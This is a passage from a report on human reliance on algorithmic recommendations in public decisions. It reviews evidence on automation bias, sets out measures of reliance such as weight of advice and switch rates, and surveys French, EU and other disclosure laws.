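| Software cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Software signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The 75.5% agreement rate in the right-hand column, read alone, would overstate the judge's deference, because the judge reached the recommended decision in 69.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the real effect is probably between two and ten points. The judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was visible, usually to be more lenient.

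These departures were not obviously mistakes. The judge misclassified people at the same rate with and without the software. Following the software every time would have tended to produce worse decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and risk tools and found frequent overrides, at most modest effects on decisions, and no sign that judges were using the tools as a shortcut. They think these findings should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. For American judges they probably should, although the review covers only a few tools. The review is weaker evidence about junior officials with long queues, because judges are used to hearing advice from people who want to persuade them and have the standing to reject it.

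Officials who often override recommendations may also do so badly. Green's review of oversight policies found that judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but typically in ways that make decisions worse. Virginia introduced a risk tool at sentencing to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, departures linked to the first three tended to be lenient, while Black offenders got longer sentences. Simulations suggested that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. Sentencing has aims besides preventing reoffending, so judges may have had other reasons for some of their choices,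 but it is hard to think of a proper one for the pattern by race.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who decided on release before trial, and found that a minority improved on the software's recommendations by overriding them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though that does little to predict misconduct. The judges' written reasons for overriding, at least if truthful, would distinguish the two groups in a way that an override rate would not.

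The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in one American county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate, often within minutes. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

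Later hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children whose cases came with the score. The teams shifted investigations from children in better health to those in worse health, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Notes of the discussions suggest that the score drew attention to information it did not contain, such as how a family's circumstances had changed since an earlier report. Grimon and Mills estimate, using two different methods, that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. Their trial involved about 170 workers, while they point out that an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge.

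In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar tool, a technical fault for a time caused the software to display wrong scores for some calls to the child protection hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that introducing the tool had changed workers' decisions, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

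This is hard to reconcile with Green's view that people usually depart from algorithms in the wrong cases. The difference is probably due partly to what the people knew. Participants in many online experiments have little information beyond what the software uses, so they have no basis for correcting it. The hotline workers could read what the caller had said and look up the family's history, so they could notice independently when a score looked odd. The doctor's letter gives the housing officer a similar check, if the officer opens it.

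### Why a low override rate can mislead

Suppose a council finds that its housing officers depart from the software's recommendation in only 2% of cases. They may be rubber-stamping the recommendations, or the recommendations may nearly always be right. The officers and the software may also be reaching the same answer separately, from plain facts such as whether an applicant has children or has somewhere to sleep that night.

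In Wisconsin, the judge and the software would have agreed in some cases even if the judge's reasons had been unrelated to the software's. In cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge chose a signature bond about 75% of the time and the software recommended one about 64% of the time. Two unrelated series of decisions with those proportions would match about 57% of the time. Similarly, in an office that refuses nearly everyone, software that labels nearly everyone "low priority" will match the officers' decisions almost perfectly, whether or not they look at it.

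A low override rate does not mean that the decisions are sound. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, rates prisoners' risk of returning to prison as low, medium or high. Psychologists, social workers and other staff use the rating in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that an external audit found a high rate of false negatives, or people who reoffended when the system had not expected them to. The audit also found that the rate of false alarms differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. If staff rarely changed a rating, they would pass these errors on to the courts. They might do so because they deferred to the system or because they would have made the same errors themselves. In the second case, the remedy would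 be better evidence about prisoners rather than more independent staff.

When a tool predicts a person's future, even the claim that it "was right" is ambiguous. Singh and Castillo note that several equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same prisoner, although they found less of this disagreement in Catalonia than in the theoretical worst case. An official who departs from one model's prediction may therefore reach a judgment that matches the prediction of another, equally accurate model.

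Agreement rates can also understate a recommendation's influence. In the child protection trial, the score changed which families got a visit and reduced injuries, yet workers did not send more investigators to families with high scores. A form that recorded only whether the decision matched the score would have missed most of that influence. An officer who overrides a quarter of the labels may examine those cases carefully and accept the rest unread. Distinguishing influence from agreement requires knowing what the official would have decided without the recommendation. A randomised trial can estimate this for a group of cases, and an official can sometimes record it for a single case.

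### What raises or lowers deference

Some of the clearest experimental evidence on deference concerns effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Annotation is very different from deciding who gets a room, but public bodies often build the same obstacle into their systems, as when a council lets an officer accept "low priority" with one click but requires a written paragraph to reject it.

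Time pressure and workload probably have a similar effect, though the evidence is less direct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name workload as a factor, based on the wider literature on automation bias. Neither source compares public offices with heavy and light caseloads. The child protection teams were also busy, but they used the score well, with the largest gains in the more complex referrals. Time pressure therefore need not lead to blind deference, and its effect may depend on whether the tool saves officials the routine work of searching old records, leaving more time for judgement, or gives them a ready-made answer.

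People who know the work seem less prone to automation bias, but the effect of knowledge is hard to separate from that of motivation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's online piecework platform for tasks in which they had no expertise and no stake, such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. In all four studies without automation bias, experts did tasks close to their normal work, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The survey suggests that much of the effect in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check the recommendations. The piecework studies are therefore a poor guide to how conscientious officials behave, though they may be a fair guide to how bored officials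 do. Thirteen studies are also too few to show how much experience a housing officer would need, or whether long experience might lead to complacency.

Evidence conflicts on whether people rely more on a tool as they become familiar with it. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions for doing a task, only the answer, or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), he reports that formats offering direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. By contrast, the Virginia judges changed their sentencing when the risk tool arrived but relied on it less as time passed, according to *The Overstated Cost of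 AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

The difference may lie in what people learned from using the tool. People come to trust a chatbot that answers correctly for a while, and then rely on it when it is wrong. A judge seldom finds out promptly whether a prediction of reoffending was right, and has other aims in sentencing besides preventing reoffending. Housing officers, too, rarely learn what became of the people they refused. If that is the explanation, a council cannot assume that its officers will become either more deferential or more sceptical, and would have to repeat any check after the tool had been in use for some time.

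The form of the advice matters beyond the choice between answers and instructions. In the child protection trial, social workers saw a number, which they could ignore, rather than a recommendation on whether to investigate. The housing officer sees a label that nearly states the outcome. A label seems more likely to encourage deference, and Spatola's results on direct answers point that way. But the trial did not compare different displays, so it cannot show that the number kept workers independent. The social workers also discussed each case as a group. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, which suggests that the discussion helped.

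Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI which found that explanations help only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a good reason to check. Neither may be true for an officer with a queue of forms. For plain factual questions, the tool's accuracy may matter more. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of delays in the US food assistance programme, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer such questions when the chatbots were accurate.

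Zerilli et al. observe that accountability makes people more critical of algorithms, and other sources support this. *Computer Says No* adds that people who feel accountable take in more information, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias. Accountability is the condition most relevant to reliance statements, because a record that others will read is one way to make an official accountable. But the people in the experiments believed somebody would judge their work. An officer who has filled in 500 forms and never heard back about any of them may not feel accountable.

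Whom people think they answer to also matters. After its experiment, the Joint Research Centre held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their answers fit a familiar pattern in office work. A housing officer who believes the council wants "low priority" applicants refused will tend to refuse them, and may be deferring more to the manager than to the software.

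## Working out how much weight a recommendation had

Before an official can record how much a recommendation counted, someone has to define "counted". It could mean that the official would have decided differently without the recommendation. It could also mean that the recommendation changed the official's own estimate of something, such as a risk, or that the official cited it as one of several grounds for the decision.

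Suppose a tax official is deciding whether to open an inquiry into a café. After reading the accounts, the official puts the risk of undeclared income at 40 out of 100. The software then shows a score of 80, and the official settles on 70. The office opens an inquiry whenever the official's estimate is 30 or more, so it would have opened one without the score. In the written decision, the official gives four grounds: low takings for that street, two late returns, a missing invoice and the software's score. The score made no difference to the outcome, but it moved the official's estimate three-quarters of the way from 40 to 80 and was one of the four stated grounds.

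If the office's threshold had been 60, the same movement would have decided the matter, and the official could have written the same four grounds. Even a move from 58 to 61 after seeing the 80 would have been decisive, because the café would then have faced an inquiry.

The café owner will care most about the outcome, since there is little point in challenging a score that didn't change it. An auditor of the software should also care about movement, because a tool that shifts hundreds of estimates will eventually push some over a threshold. Stated grounds are the weakest evidence because the official chooses them, and the judge in *Loomis* could easily name grounds other than the risk score. In a reliance statement, the degree of reliance means how far the output changed the outcome or was needed for it. Movement and stated grounds are evidence of that degree but can't substitute for it.

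Even the question "would the decision have differed without it?" needs some care. The score of 80 might prompt the official to recheck the accounts and discover the missing invoice. The official could then truthfully say that the invoice justified the inquiry, although nobody would have found it without the score. A statement that mentioned only the invoice would leave out the software's part, so the official should also record what prompted the search.

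### Movement towards a number

Where both the official and the software give a number, the usual measure of movement is the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's advice on a continuous scale. The formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

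For the café, that is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75. An official who ignored the score would get 0, and one who adopted it outright would get 1. A result above 1 means the official went past the software's number, and a negative result means the official moved away from it.

The formula only works if someone recorded the official's first estimate. A final figure of 70 beside a score of 80 could come from an official who started at 70 and did not move, or from one who started at 0 and moved almost all the way to the score. The formula also fails when the score equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. An official who estimated 80, saw a score of 80 and kept the same figure may have ignored the score, or may have taken it as permission to stop checking.

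The measure can also mislead when the official's first figure is close to the recommendation. An official who starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 84 has a weight of advice of 3, which suggests extreme deference even though the figure moved only six points. Researchers often discard such cases or cap the results, and these choices affect the answer. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) put the weight on a personal AI's advice at 0.55 when it pooled all the forecasts, a method that gives more influence to cases where the person and the AI started far apart. The figure was 0.41 when it averaged across participants, left out gaps of less than five units and limited every result to between 0 and 1. A council publishing such a figure would have to publish the method with it.

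The formula also credits the software with everything that happened between the two estimates, which better arithmetic cannot fix. If the tax official reread the accounts in the meantime and noticed the late returns, some of the 30 points are due to those returns.

Researchers can adapt the calculation to rankings, which is useful because public bodies often rank applicants. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three company shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each share had moved. Someone who began with B, A, C when the AI favoured A, B, C was two places away, and switching to the AI's order covered the whole distance and scored 1. The calculation could not include the 35 participants who had chosen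 the AI's ranking before they heard it, because they had no distance to cover.

### Switches in yes-or-no decisions

When a housing officer can only offer or refuse a room, there is no distance to measure between decisions. The usual substitute is the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. It is the share of cases in which the official changed their decision to match the recommendation, out of all cases in which their first decision differed from it. The agreement rate counts every case in which the final decision matches the recommendation, including those in which the first decision already did.

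In the following invented example, two officers each decide 200 applications and always keep their first decision when the software agrees with it.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| First decision matched the recommendation | 160 | 188 |
| First decision differed | 40 | 12 |
| Officer then switched to match | 30 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 17% |

Officer A gives way to the software in three out of four disagreements, while Officer B hardly ever does. A manager who saw only their agreement rates would think that they used the software in the same way.

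In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those, a switch rate of 79.2%. Professors switched less often (65.8%) than senior trainees (84.0%) or junior ones (79.7%). Switching mostly helped, because 379 of the 395 accepted answers were correct. However, 46 correct diagnoses became wrong, and in 33 of those the clinician had initially agreed with the AI, so the switch rate does not include them.

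It also leaves out any influence the advice had when it agreed with the officer's first decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such a case. The officer may have been sure already, or may have dropped a planned phone call to the applicant's doctor because the label made it seem unnecessary.

If nobody recorded a first decision, researchers can estimate the influence by comparing groups, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. Suppose 40% of officers who never see the label disagree with it in a particular case, but only 10% of those who see it do. The label seems to have removed 30 of the 40 points of disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. The same calculation can be done roughly for the bail trial in Wisconsin. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases where the judge had not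 seen it and 24.5% where the judge had, so showing it removed a little under a fifth of the disagreement. Given the trial's margin of error, the true share could be from about a twentieth to a third. This estimate describes the judge's overall behaviour and cannot identify the defendants whose cases came out differently.

A switch rate also needs many cases. For one decision, all an official can record is whether a switch took place.

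### When reliance is appropriate

None of these figures measures whether the official was right to move. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, but they disagree about how to count it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three approaches. These approaches treat some cases differently, such as when an official decides wrongly at first, receives a wrong recommendation and stays wrong. Ten of the studies used an approach that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten would leave the case out, since the recommendation may have had no effect, and the remaining two would class it as harmful reliance. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

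Judging by results is also unfair to officials. If software is right nine times in ten and nothing in the file suggests that this case is an exception, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. When the person and the AI disagree, the ideal decision-maker chooses whichever option is more likely to give the better result. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of these disagreements in which the ideal decision-maker would side with the AI. Someone who sides with the AI more often than that is over-relying, and someone who does so less often is under-relying.

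An official can rely on the software the right amount overall but still follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose a housing officer and the software disagree on 100 applications. The software is right about 60 and the officer about 40, and the papers contain enough information to tell who is right in each case. An ideal officer would follow the software 60 times and get all 100 right. The actual officer also follows it 60 times, but it is wrong in 20 of those cases, and the officer rejects it in 20 cases where it is right. That makes 60 correct decisions, the same number the officer would have got by following the software every time. A colleague who over-relies on the software, following it 80 times, including all 60 cases where it is right, gets 80 correct.

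Guo and colleagues separate these two faults. They call the loss from following the software too often or too seldom "reliance loss", and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss" (in the sense of telling cases apart). They measure both against the most a person could gain by combining the two sources well. In the example, always following the software gets 60 decisions right and the ideal gets 100, so the possible gain is 40. The first officer loses all 40 to discrimination loss. The colleague loses 20, or half, and all of it is reliance loss, because nobody who followed the software 80 times could have got more than 80 right.

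The colleague needs to know that the software is wrong more often than they suppose. The first officer already follows it at the right rate but needs to know which kinds of application it gets wrong. Telling that officer to be more sceptical in general would probably make their decisions worse.

Researchers can easily confuse following an AI too often with following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Bansal and others, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and the researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often but lost very little by it. They lost much more by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who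 made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it.

A more recent experiment had a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI designed to be right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The extra detail raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people became more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). If the council's software were wrong about most applicants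 with heart conditions, the same change in behaviour would harm those applicants.

Guo and colleagues' method is limited for public decisions because it covers only a choice between two recommendations and needs a way of scoring outcomes. A council might learn that an applicant it refused later slept on the street, but it would still have to decide how bad that was compared with leaving another family without a room. The method also leaves out how the official reached the decision. An officer who follows a correct label without opening the doctor's letter has relied on the label appropriately in Guo and colleagues' sense, but may still have acted unlawfully.

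### Recommendations with no correct answer

For some recommendations there will never be a correct answer to check against. An official might ask a large language model which of two equally needy applicants should get the only free room. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, suggest asking how widely such a recommendation holds. They use four sets of tests:

- Ask the model the same question several times.
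- Reword the question without changing its substance, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better.
- Ask about narrower cases, such as applicants with a heart condition.
- Ask about wider or related cases, such as applicants for permanent housing.

If the recommendation changes when somebody repeats or rewords the question, it has no warrant, meaning no adequate support even for the case at hand. If it changes only in some narrower cases, the warrant is conditional, and the official should find out whether one of those cases applies. A recommendation that fails only in the wider or related cases has basic warrant, and one that passes every test has strong warrant.

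Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 everyday and professional questions. Depending on the model, between 25 and 81 of the recommendations had no warrant. The models' confidence ratings were an unreliable guide to warrant. Two models gave 100% confidence ratings on whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both reversed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. People who answered the same questions separately agreed more when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, and this correlation was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

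That agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the recommendations were good, since people can share a prejudice. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model that rarely changes its answers could have strong warrant for all its recommendations, and that no set of tests can cover every relevant variation. The tests are better at exposing bad recommendations than at confirming good ones. An official who learned that the model picked the other applicant when the names were reordered would have an excellent reason to give its answer no weight.

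Vardi and Sedoc call the record of the test results a "reliance certificate". It describes how a model behaved, not how an official used its answer. A council could keep one with a reliance statement as evidence of whether the official had good grounds for relying on the model.

### Whether people know what influenced them

A reliance statement depends on the official's own account, and psychologists have long doubted such accounts. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of something that strongly influenced them, or are aware of it but don't realise it affected them. If this is true of the housing officer, the officer may sincerely credit the doctor's letter for the decision because medical evidence is what should matter in such a case.

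Researchers can test this by giving people many choices, estimating from those choices how heavily each factor counted, and comparing the estimates with what the people say. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* did this for everyday choices between options with several features, and people reported their weights much more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's review would suggest. The average correlation between reported and calculated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the overall method they had used, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing. These were controlled experiments in which the features were plain to see, whereas an official's file is messier and the official may have a reason to deny that the software mattered.

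Doctors did less well in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI's suggestion shifted the prescribed fluids by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. Some suggestions came with an explanation, and the doctors later rated how useful the explanations had been. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they had followed the explained suggestions. This is a reason to be wary of feedback forms, but it is only indirect evidence about reliance statements. The doctors gave one rating at the end instead of an account of each decision, and a doctor can find an explanation useless and still take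 the advice.

The closest match to a reliance statement comes from an experiment in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). In it, 278 people rated four products before and after reading an AI summary and some customer reviews, then ranked the sources by how helpful each had been. The researchers could compare these rankings with how much each source had changed people's ratings. People ranked the more influential source higher in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had changed their ratings more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

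The two-thirds figure is not very reassuring, because people nearly always preferred the reviews and the reviews were usually the stronger influence. Somebody who answered "the reviews" every time would probably have scored about as well. The lopsided errors are more informative, because they suggest that people tend to understate an AI's influence when they also have a human source to credit. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from refusing somebody a home. But the housing officer also has a human source to credit, since a doctor's letter is a more respectable reason to give than a label.

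People can sometimes tell that an AI has influenced them. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants whose AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values were more likely to change their rankings (59% did, against 35% of the others) and reported that the AI had influenced them more. Yet they did not rate it as more correct or more trustworthy, so the researchers would have missed the effect if they had asked only about trust. Similarly, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. Asking an official "how far do you trust this tool?" will therefore reveal little about any particular decision.

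People also misjudge how often they use AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. An official who fills in a statement at the end of the week from a general impression of how they work is likely to make a similar mistake.

### What an official can truthfully report

An official can say what the software showed, whether they saw it before or after reading the file, which documents they opened and what they checked. Describing these events soon afterwards takes no special insight, and a system log can confirm some of them. The official can also say whether their view changed, but only if they had formed one before seeing the recommendation, so it matters a great deal whether the office asks for a first view. An official who saw the recommendation first has no earlier view to compare, and should say so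 instead of claiming to have reached the decision independently.

Officials can only estimate what they would have decided without the recommendation. If an official recorded a decision to offer the room and then refused it after seeing the label, that is good evidence that the label changed the decision, unless the official also found something new in the file. Without a recorded first decision, the official is guessing, and the studies of self-report suggest that such guesses tend to understate the software's influence. The official should still answer, because nobody else is better placed to, but can honestly say no more than "I would probably have offered a room".

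An official cannot truthfully write that the score was "30% of the decision". This could mean that the official's estimate moved 30% of the way to the score, that the score had a 30% chance of changing the outcome, or that it mattered a little less than half as much as everything else together, and people cannot observe any of these in their own minds. If the tax official has recorded both estimates, the office can calculate the 0.75 itself. It should label the figure as movement towards the software's score. Otherwise, a reader could think the software made three-quarters of the decision, even though the café would have faced the inquiry anyway.

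## Where the law already requires disclosure of an algorithm's part

Laws and official policies in several countries require public bodies or businesses to disclose that software played a part in a decision, but very few require them to disclose how large that part was. These rules also differ in what triggers the duty, whether it covers decisions that a person signed, and who receives the information. The second difference matters most to the woman refused emergency housing. An officer signed her refusal, so a duty limited to solely automated decisions may not entitle her to any disclosure.

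| Law or policy | What triggers it | Does it cover signed decisions? | What the body must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article R311-3-1-2 | An administrative decision based at least partly on an algorithm | Yes | The degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution | The affected person, on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with significant effects, based on the output of a high-risk system | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request |
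| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system that makes or assists an administrative decision | Yes | The system's role, its output and the principal factors in the decision | The affected person, with a refusal, except for the lowest-impact systems |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Only if the person's part was not meaningful | Information about the decision | The affected person |
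| Australia, Privacy Act | A program that makes a significant decision or contributes directly and substantially to one | Yes | The kinds of decision and of personal information involved | Anyone who reads the privacy policy |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | An output that materially influences a business's decision | Yes | The role the system played | The affected person, within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
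| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | An output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Yes, though one department argues that human review can change this | No account of the individual decision | The public can see an inventory of tools |

### France: degree and mode of contribution

French law comes closest to requiring a reliance statement. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a decree that took effect that September, added Article R311-3-1-2 to the code on relations between the public and the administration. A person who is the subject of an individual decision based on an algorithm can ask the administration for four things:

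- the degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters it applied to the person's situation and, where relevant, their weighting
- the operations it carried out.

When someone asks how much an algorithm counted in a decision, the French administration must answer in an intelligible form. The explanatory notice printed with the decree describes algorithms that "participated" in the basis of a decision, so the right to ask still applies when an official has signed it. A woman refused a room by a town hall could ask how much the score had counted even if an officer had read every page of her file.

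The decree doesn't define "degree" or "mode". The natural reading is that "mode" means how the output entered the decision, such as through a label on the officer's screen or a filter that removed some applications beforehand, and "degree" means how much the output counted. Both differ from the weighting of the parameters. If a heart condition added five points to an applicant's score, that weighting would help explain why the software produced a score of 31, but not how the officer used the score.

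An administration can accurately say how much an algorithm contributed to a decision only if somebody recorded what happened, and the decree does not require officials to write anything down when they decide. Article 47 of the French data protection act requires the body responsible for the algorithm to understand it well enough to explain in detail how it processed the person's case. That helps the administration explain what the software did. To explain how the officer used the software's output, a town hall without a record would have to rely on memory or describe its usual practice.

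The right also has exceptions. The administration can withhold information to protect secrets recognised by law. If it doesn't reply within a month, that counts as a refusal, and the person can then go to CADA, the commission that handles disputes over access to administrative documents. University admissions have their own rules, which protect the secrecy of selection panels' deliberations. When the Constitutional Council upheld those rules in 2020, it added that after the admissions round each institution must publish the criteria it used and the extent to which it used algorithms to examine applications. An applicant can therefore learn how far the institution relied on algorithms for the whole intake, but not for their own file.

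The decision itself must disclose that an algorithm was used, give the algorithm's purpose, and explain how to ask for more information and how to complain to CADA. The Senate added this requirement against the government's advice, because without it people might not know that an algorithm was used and so could not use their right of access.

That fear seems to have been justified. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, describe how researchers at a university near Paris used French access rights in 2023 to make 14 requests about 14 algorithms. Public bodies and companies ran these algorithms, which ranged from one that opens a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. The researchers relied on up to three legal grounds: the administrative code, data protection law and the right to see public source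 code. Only six requests received an answer on the substance. Five were refused, and in response to the sixth, the national employment agency supplied the source code of software that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

Fourteen requests to a deliberately mixed group of organisations cannot give a compliance rate for Article R311-3-1-2. But the one successful request shows that a person could get full access to the software and still know nothing about how staff relied on it. Source code would not tell a jobseeker, for example, whether an adviser had left an email unread because of its ranking.

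Ducros and colleagues then collected 163 court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that involved Article L311-3-1, the parent provision of the right. They describe their conclusions as rather sombre and call the right ineffective in the study's title. Over the same period they found only two relevant rulings on access to source code. They had also hoped to study CADA's opinions, but CADA could not release a full set because it had neither the software nor the staff to remove people's names. One of the researchers filed a complaint about this with CADA itself. CADA agreed that it lacked the means and gave itself a year to release the older opinions, but missed the deadline.

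According to the study, the other rules on algorithms can be enforced only if people are told that an algorithm was used. A person who doesn't know that software was involved cannot argue that the law forbade its use or that the calculation was discriminatory. Likewise, the right under French law to know how much an algorithm contributed to a decision has little practical value if the decision letter doesn't mention the algorithm or the official kept no record of how much weight they gave it.

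### The system's role in EU and Canadian decisions

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, the body using an AI system, makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that an official makes personally and signs, if they are based on the system's output.

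"Role" is a looser word than the French "degree". A council could write in every refusal letter that software suggests a priority and an officer decides, which would tell the woman little more than a notice that AI was used would. She could argue that such a general sentence is not a meaningful explanation, and that a label that changed the outcome must be one of the main elements of the decision. That is a good argument, but Ducros and colleagues thought it too early to study how Article 86 works, and its wording does not require a council to estimate what the officer would have decided without the label.

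Two other articles concern the people who oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that they can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. A deployer must also tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. These articles cover whether the officer can disagree and whether people are told about the system, so a council could comply with both and have no record of whether the officer followed the label in a particular case.

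Reliance also affects whether a system is high-risk. Article 6 exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions, such as a tool that only performs a narrow procedural task. But the provider makes this assessment before the system goes on the market, and so before any official has used it. Software that the provider expects to be a minor aid may become the main thing a busy office looks at. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not apply to the housing score.

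The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 account. The earlier date is for the listed uses, such as decisions about benefits, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26, along with the rest of the chapter on high-risk systems. Whether it affects Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in the chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance, which was due to apply from August 2026. Someone refused a benefit today could argue that the right in Article 86 already exists. A public body could answer that the right does not yet cover any system, because the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply yet.

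EU data protection law may help in the meantime. The 2023 *SCHUFA* case concerned a German company that sold credit scores to lenders. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The applicant then has the protections that apply to automated decisions, even if the lender's employee approves or refuses the loan. To use the ruling, though, somebody has to show how heavily the lender relied on the score.

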